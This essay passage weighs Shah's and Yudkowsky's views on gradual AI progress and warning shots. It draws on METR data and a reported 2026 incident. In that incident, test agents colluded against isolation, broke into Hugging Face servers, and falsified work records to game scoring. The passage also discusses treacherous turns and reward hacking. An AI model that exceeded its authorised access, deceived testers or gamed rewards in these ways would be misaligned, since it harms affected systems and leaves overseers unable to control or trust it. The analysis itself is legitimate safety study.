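Whether EfficientZero counted as a sudden jump depended on how progress was measured. The program learned Atari games from 100,000 frames of play, while MuZero had apparently used 200 million, 2,000 times as many. Yudkowsky first thought that, if true, this falsified Christiano's view as applied to AI at the time. Shah looked at the game scores, saw an improvement of about 2.8 times on the previous best, and said the result was a bigger deal than he had first thought but "still feels not crazy". Yudkowsky replied that the right measure was how many frames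 the older method would need to do equally well, rather than the scores. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that it would need about four times as many. Yudkowsky then agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was ordinary for software, and conceded the point to Christiano.

The best protection against this problem is to choose the measure before seeing the results. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, records how long its test tasks take skilled people, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It originally found that this length doubled every seven months. By early 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*, it was growing about tenfold a year, or doubling roughly every three and a half months. Growth sped up without a leap between one model and the next, so it fits Shah's definition of continuous progress. But a forecast that extended the old trend would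 have been badly wrong within two years. *METR Time Horizons* links the faster growth to spending on reinforcement learning, so the change looks a little like Yudkowsky's added gear.

### How steady gains can look like a jump

Some results since then look much more abrupt. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they finished. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so.

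Neither result proves that the underlying ability jumped. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and one mistake ruins it:

| Reliability per step | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 90% |

A tester who saw only the first and last rows would report that the model had gone from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding. A set of problems of about equal difficulty produces a similar jump, because a steadily improving model fails nearly all of them and then, soon afterwards, solves nearly all of them.

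The example has limits, however, because its outcome fits two explanations. The newer models may make fewer mistakes per step. If GPT-5.6 Sol would really have finished one run in ten, and its successors nine in ten, then mistakes per step must have fallen about 22-fold, whatever the number of steps, which is a big improvement between one model and its successors. Alternatively, the older model may have been good at every step but one, and unable to do that one at all. In that case the newer models gained a missing part, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest.

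METR's figures also suggest that real tasks are not chains of equally risky steps. If they were, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR estimated these lengths at about 70 minutes and 12 hours, so the first was only about a tenth of the second. Some short tasks evidently contain obstacles that the model cannot get past, while it handles some long ones easily.

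Models can also catch their own mistakes, and Todd suggests that METR's trend might bend upwards once they have learned general planning and error correction. In the table, a model with 99% reliability per step finishes 37% of the time. If it learns to correct nine mistakes out of ten, only one step in a thousand is left with an uncorrected mistake, and it finishes 90% of the time. This one skill, useful in almost every field, would help as much as a tenfold improvement in everything else. Shah could reply that models are likely to learn to catch three mistakes in ten before they catch nine, and DeepSeek's results suggest that the skill grows during training.

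### AI that speeds up AI research

An advance that speeds up further progress would matter most if it sped up AI research itself. In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was as good as before, METR concluded that AI coding tools had at least doubled what a researcher gets done. In one standard economic model, if researchers used to spend half their time on code, their total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8, because the other half of their work limits the gain.

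Four months later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that progress would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but at Anthropic it had not slowed by October 2026.

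A doubling of speed fits Shah's definition of gradual progress. It also resembles the early stage of Yudkowsky's story, in which AI contributes to progress but still depends on human effort, as at Anthropic, where people were still choosing the goals.

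## Warning shots and what weaker systems can teach

A warning shot is a visible AI failure, short of catastrophe, that reveals a danger that larger systems would also pose. Shah and Yudkowsky both expect warning shots. Shah thinks developers will probably learn enough from them to fix the problem. Yudkowsky thinks developers will find ways to hide the problem but no way to solve it.

### Shah's argument from survivable failures

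When Shah spoke to AI Impacts in August 2019, he said gradual progress was his strongest reason for optimism. If AI systems improve gradually, he argued, they will probably fail in ways people survive before they fail in ways that kill everyone. Developers can then correct a system while it is in use and apply what they learn to the next one.

He expected deception to show up early too. Somebody would switch off an AI system that pursued its own goals without taking account of people, so he found it hard to picture AI causing extinction without deceiving anyone, except in a world where people slowly hand the economy over to AI systems. He would be very surprised if a system managed a fatal deception and no earlier system had tried a smaller one. He thought people would notice that a system had left out something it clearly knew, and would investigate. He admitted that they might mistake the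 omission for an ordinary error, and that he had no particular argument against this. But he thought more powerful systems would be easier to inspect, because they would use more of the concepts people use. Researchers might even find a neuron that responds when one person in a conversation is trying to deceive the other.

Shah's argument also depends on developers correcting the cause of a failure, which he knew several people would dispute. His evidence was that a great deal of fairness research followed once someone noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example is good evidence that researchers work on a problem once they have seen it, but weaker evidence that they solve it in time, because an unfair system does not stop people from correcting it later.

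Asya Bergal asked Shah whether competition would push developers to build more powerful systems despite safety failures. Shah thought this somewhat unlikely, because extinction would be just as bad for the winner of the race. He also doubted that anyone in a gradual race could point to a moment when they had won. But the risk of extinction won't deter a developer that wrongly believes its system is safe, so his answer works only if the warnings convince people.

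### His probabilities

Shah gave rough figures in that interview, and more in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021* (2021), published four days before he emailed Yudkowsky his draft. In the table, "longtermists" means people who give great weight to the far future. They did much of the early work on AI safety.

| Year | Condition | Chance of disaster |
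|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Longtermists do nothing more | about 10% |
| 2019 | AI leaps from below human level to far above it within a week | about 70% |
| 2021 | People do what they can to prevent it | about 5% |
| 2021 | Longtermists do nothing, but others still try | about 10% |
| 2021 | Nobody tries, even if a system is obviously causing harm in training | 33% to 70% |

All of these figures cover only AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, not dangers such as terrorists misusing AI. Shah gave the first as a 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, before taking other researchers' opinions into account. He trusted the 70% figure even less than the others because he did not know what such a world would look like. In 2021 he told the Future of Life Institute that he had given the 5% and 10% answers before and was too anchored on them to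 revise them, so they are weak evidence that his opinion had stayed the same.

The two figures from 2019 are consistent only if a sudden leap is unlikely. If the chance of disaster is 70% after a leap and 10% overall, the probability of a leap is at most one in seven, and it can be that high only if gradual progress carries no risk. If the probability of a leap is 5%, it accounts for 3.5 of the 10 percentage points, and gradual progress carries a risk of about 7%.

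In 2021, Shah estimated that even without longtermists, everyone else's efforts would reduce the risk from somewhere between 33% and 70% to 10%, a cut of at least two thirds. Yet he had become less sure of those efforts. He told the Future of Life Institute that companies would certainly train their systems on human preferences, but that it was not obvious they would notice hidden failures without teams dedicated to looking for them.

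### Yudkowsky's reply

In the story of the scaled-up MuZero that Shah and Yudkowsky discuss, the system's attempts to manipulate people cause "an enormous fuss". Shah could see how this would end in catastrophe if the warning didn't worry the programmers. Yudkowsky answered that it would worry them. He set the story at DeepMind, expected that at least one person there had read his work, and was willing to suppose that its head, Demis Hassabis, understood the danger. But he thought they would know only how to make the warning sign go away. Meanwhile AGI would keep getting easier for others to build, and DeepMind could only wait for somebody else to destroy the world.

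Yudkowsky had told Christiano much the same in September. In their log, he said that before any AI system fully understands its situation, there will be one that "partially grasps the big picture" and avoids some of the things its operators would object to. He thought the operators would most likely be pleased with it. Wiser operators would, in his view, back off and try to align it, but they would fail, and somebody else would go ahead. He also did not expect a crisis to make the rest of the world sensible. He complained that during the Covid pandemic, rich countries had stopped hurrying to build vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed, and regulators had kept to their usual pace.

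Yudkowsky gave Shah several reasons to think that no fix would be available. Developers usually correct a system by labelling its bad outputs and training it to avoid them. With a superintelligent system, the first bad output could kill everyone who might have labelled it. Developers could instead train a weaker system on safe tasks, such as answering emails, and hope that its good behaviour carried over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky expected its abilities to carry over but not its willingness to accept correction. He pointed out that humans built Moon rockets with abilities that had evolved because they helped their ancestors reproduce, and did so without much caring whether the rockets would bring them more descendants.

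Shah saw no strong reason to be confident that such training would work or that it would fail. He suggested that AI assistants could search for situations in which a system would behave badly, so that developers could train the system on those situations. Yudkowsky had thought of similar methods and did not expect them to be enough. He said that better tools for looking inside a network would not save anyone either, because developers would only get stronger evidence that the network was planning to kill them.

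Shah granted that Yudkowsky's conclusion would follow if alignment were as hard as Yudkowsky believed. In that case, without an agreement among developers not to race, he said it "seems like we're in trouble". On 13 November he listed three premises that would make him very pessimistic: that superintelligence is coming soon, that it pursues the wrong goal by default, and that nobody has a technical way to prevent this or a realistic prospect of finding one. He disputed the last two. So they disagree less about whether warnings will come than about whether developers can find a fix. Gradual progress gives developers more time and more systems to study, but a fix may not exist.

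### The first try

On 7 November, Ngo recalled that whenever he thought Yudkowsky was calling something impossible, Yudkowsky would say it was only really hard. Yudkowsky added that he meant hard "to do correctly on your first try when a failed attempt kills you". Shah wondered whether this was the crux and pointed out that people could mean two different things by it.

They could mean that if you build a superintelligence you cannot control, and you have got its alignment wrong, you die. Shah thought this was clearly true. Or they could mean that nothing you try on weaker systems tells you much about the superintelligence. He mostly disagreed with that, but if Yudkowsky believed it, it would go a long way towards explaining why he was so confident of doom. Shah could see three arguments for it:

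- Weaker systems may respond well to alignment methods only because they lack the core of general intelligence that Yudkowsky believes in.
- They may already have the wrong goals, and behave well only so that they survive until they can turn on people. Researchers call this a treacherous turn.
- AI may improve so quickly that nobody has much time to study the systems just below the dangerous level.

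Gradual progress would weaken the argument about the core, because researchers could test their methods on systems that have some of the machinery for planning. It would also help with the shortage of time if the steps were slow as well as small. It would help less with the treacherous turn, because a system whose abilities grow in small steps can still have a reason to behave well while people are watching. Shah, however, expects that some earlier system will attempt one too soon and get caught.

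Yudkowsky acknowledged that early failures can teach something. He gave the example of the 1950s Dartmouth Project, whose researchers hoped to make great progress towards AI in one summer. Their failure taught them that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but not how to build AGI the following year.

The example can also support Shah, because researchers kept working after the 1950s. They failed in many other ways over the next seventy years, survived every failure, and used what they learned to build today's systems. For Shah to be right, researchers must learn this way much faster, from enough survivable failures in systems similar enough to the dangerous ones, before the first fatal failure. Yudkowsky expects researchers to become discouraged and then run out of time before they find the answer.

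Shah offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would grow more pessimistic as they saw their ideas fail. He withdrew the offer when he realised that Yudkowsky meant a failure that would kill everyone, leaving nobody to collect. But part of the disagreement can be tested earlier, by seeing whether developers who fix one failure prevent the next one in a more capable system.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

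Shah had told AI Impacts that studies of how AI researchers deal with problems could change his mind about whether they would fix them. A case arose in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's (2026) report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

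OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It was a serious failure that everyone survived, as Shah's argument predicts. Sabin reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during tests.

The agents also tried to deceive the people testing them. They wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had reached their answers, so they looked for ways to falsify records of their work. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the records they evaluated. This supports Shah's view that deception will show before it can be fatal, and counts against the idea Yudkowsky put to Christiano that a system will wait until it can hide everything. But the incident shows only that some AI systems deceive people early, because nobody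 can count the systems that wait.

People were slower to react than Shah's argument requires. According to OpenAI, an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. Sabin reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but that staff decided the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team repaired the system and let testing resume, and by 8 July agents were sending messages and reaching the internet again. OpenAI began to stop the test runs on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

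The early July repair looks much like the surface fix that Yudkowsky described. It removed the means the agents had used to misbehave but did not change how they behaved, and within days they had found other means. In his story, though, the developers understand the problem and still can't solve it, whereas the leaders of OpenAI's repair did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant. The episode therefore weakens Shah's claim that developers will look for the cause, but it doesn't show that they couldn't have removed it.

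OpenAI investigated the cause after 19 July and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, and that agents did this more often as one training run went on. It also found that agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed the training of its most advanced systems, and set stricter alignment requirements for every stage of model development. It also put more computing power into monitoring what models write while they reason.

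This is much closer to what Shah expected. If bad rewards helped to cause the behaviour, better rewards may reduce it. But some of the agents joined the attack even though they had recognised that it went beyond their task. OpenAI quotes one that called it "arguably unauthorized". Yudkowsky expects this sort of gap between knowing a limit and respecting it to become fatal.

He also replied that a careful developer can't stop everyone else. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

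### Whether the fixes work

Sabin reported that in late August OpenAI was also still delaying the release of its upcoming Astra model, and pausing some work on its models, while it reconsidered its safety practices. This supports Shah's answer to Bergal, because a delay gives competitors time to catch up. But a delay helps only if developers use it to remove the cause, and they have struggled to remove this kind of cause before.

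The agents in July were cheating on a test, and researchers had seen AI systems cheat for at least ten years. OpenAI recalls a program from about a decade ago that learned to play a boat-racing game. It collected the same targets over and over for rewards instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI says it has invested significantly in finding and patching such tricks, but that they have become more complex as models have become more capable. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software found an unknown security flaw, copied the original and received a high reward.

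This history resembles Yudkowsky's Dartmouth example. Researchers learned from the boat race that a system may earn its rewards in ways nobody intended, but they didn't learn how to prevent this in systems that can find new ways to do it. Shah could reply that developers learn from each failure what to look for. After the break-in, OpenAI improved its monitors so that they caught more of the behaviour seen in July. But OpenAI already knew what that behaviour looked like, and a monitor adjusted to catch one failure may miss the next.

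Shah had also hoped that AI assistants would help people find and understand such failures, and the investigation shows they can help a little. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand extremely long records to examine, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Yudkowsky never denied that AI could do modest work like reading records after a break-in, but he did deny that it would be enough. Such work is far from finding a way to align a superintelligence. It would be much stronger evidence against his view if AI systems helped find a method that removed a failure from one model and kept it from returning in a more capable one.
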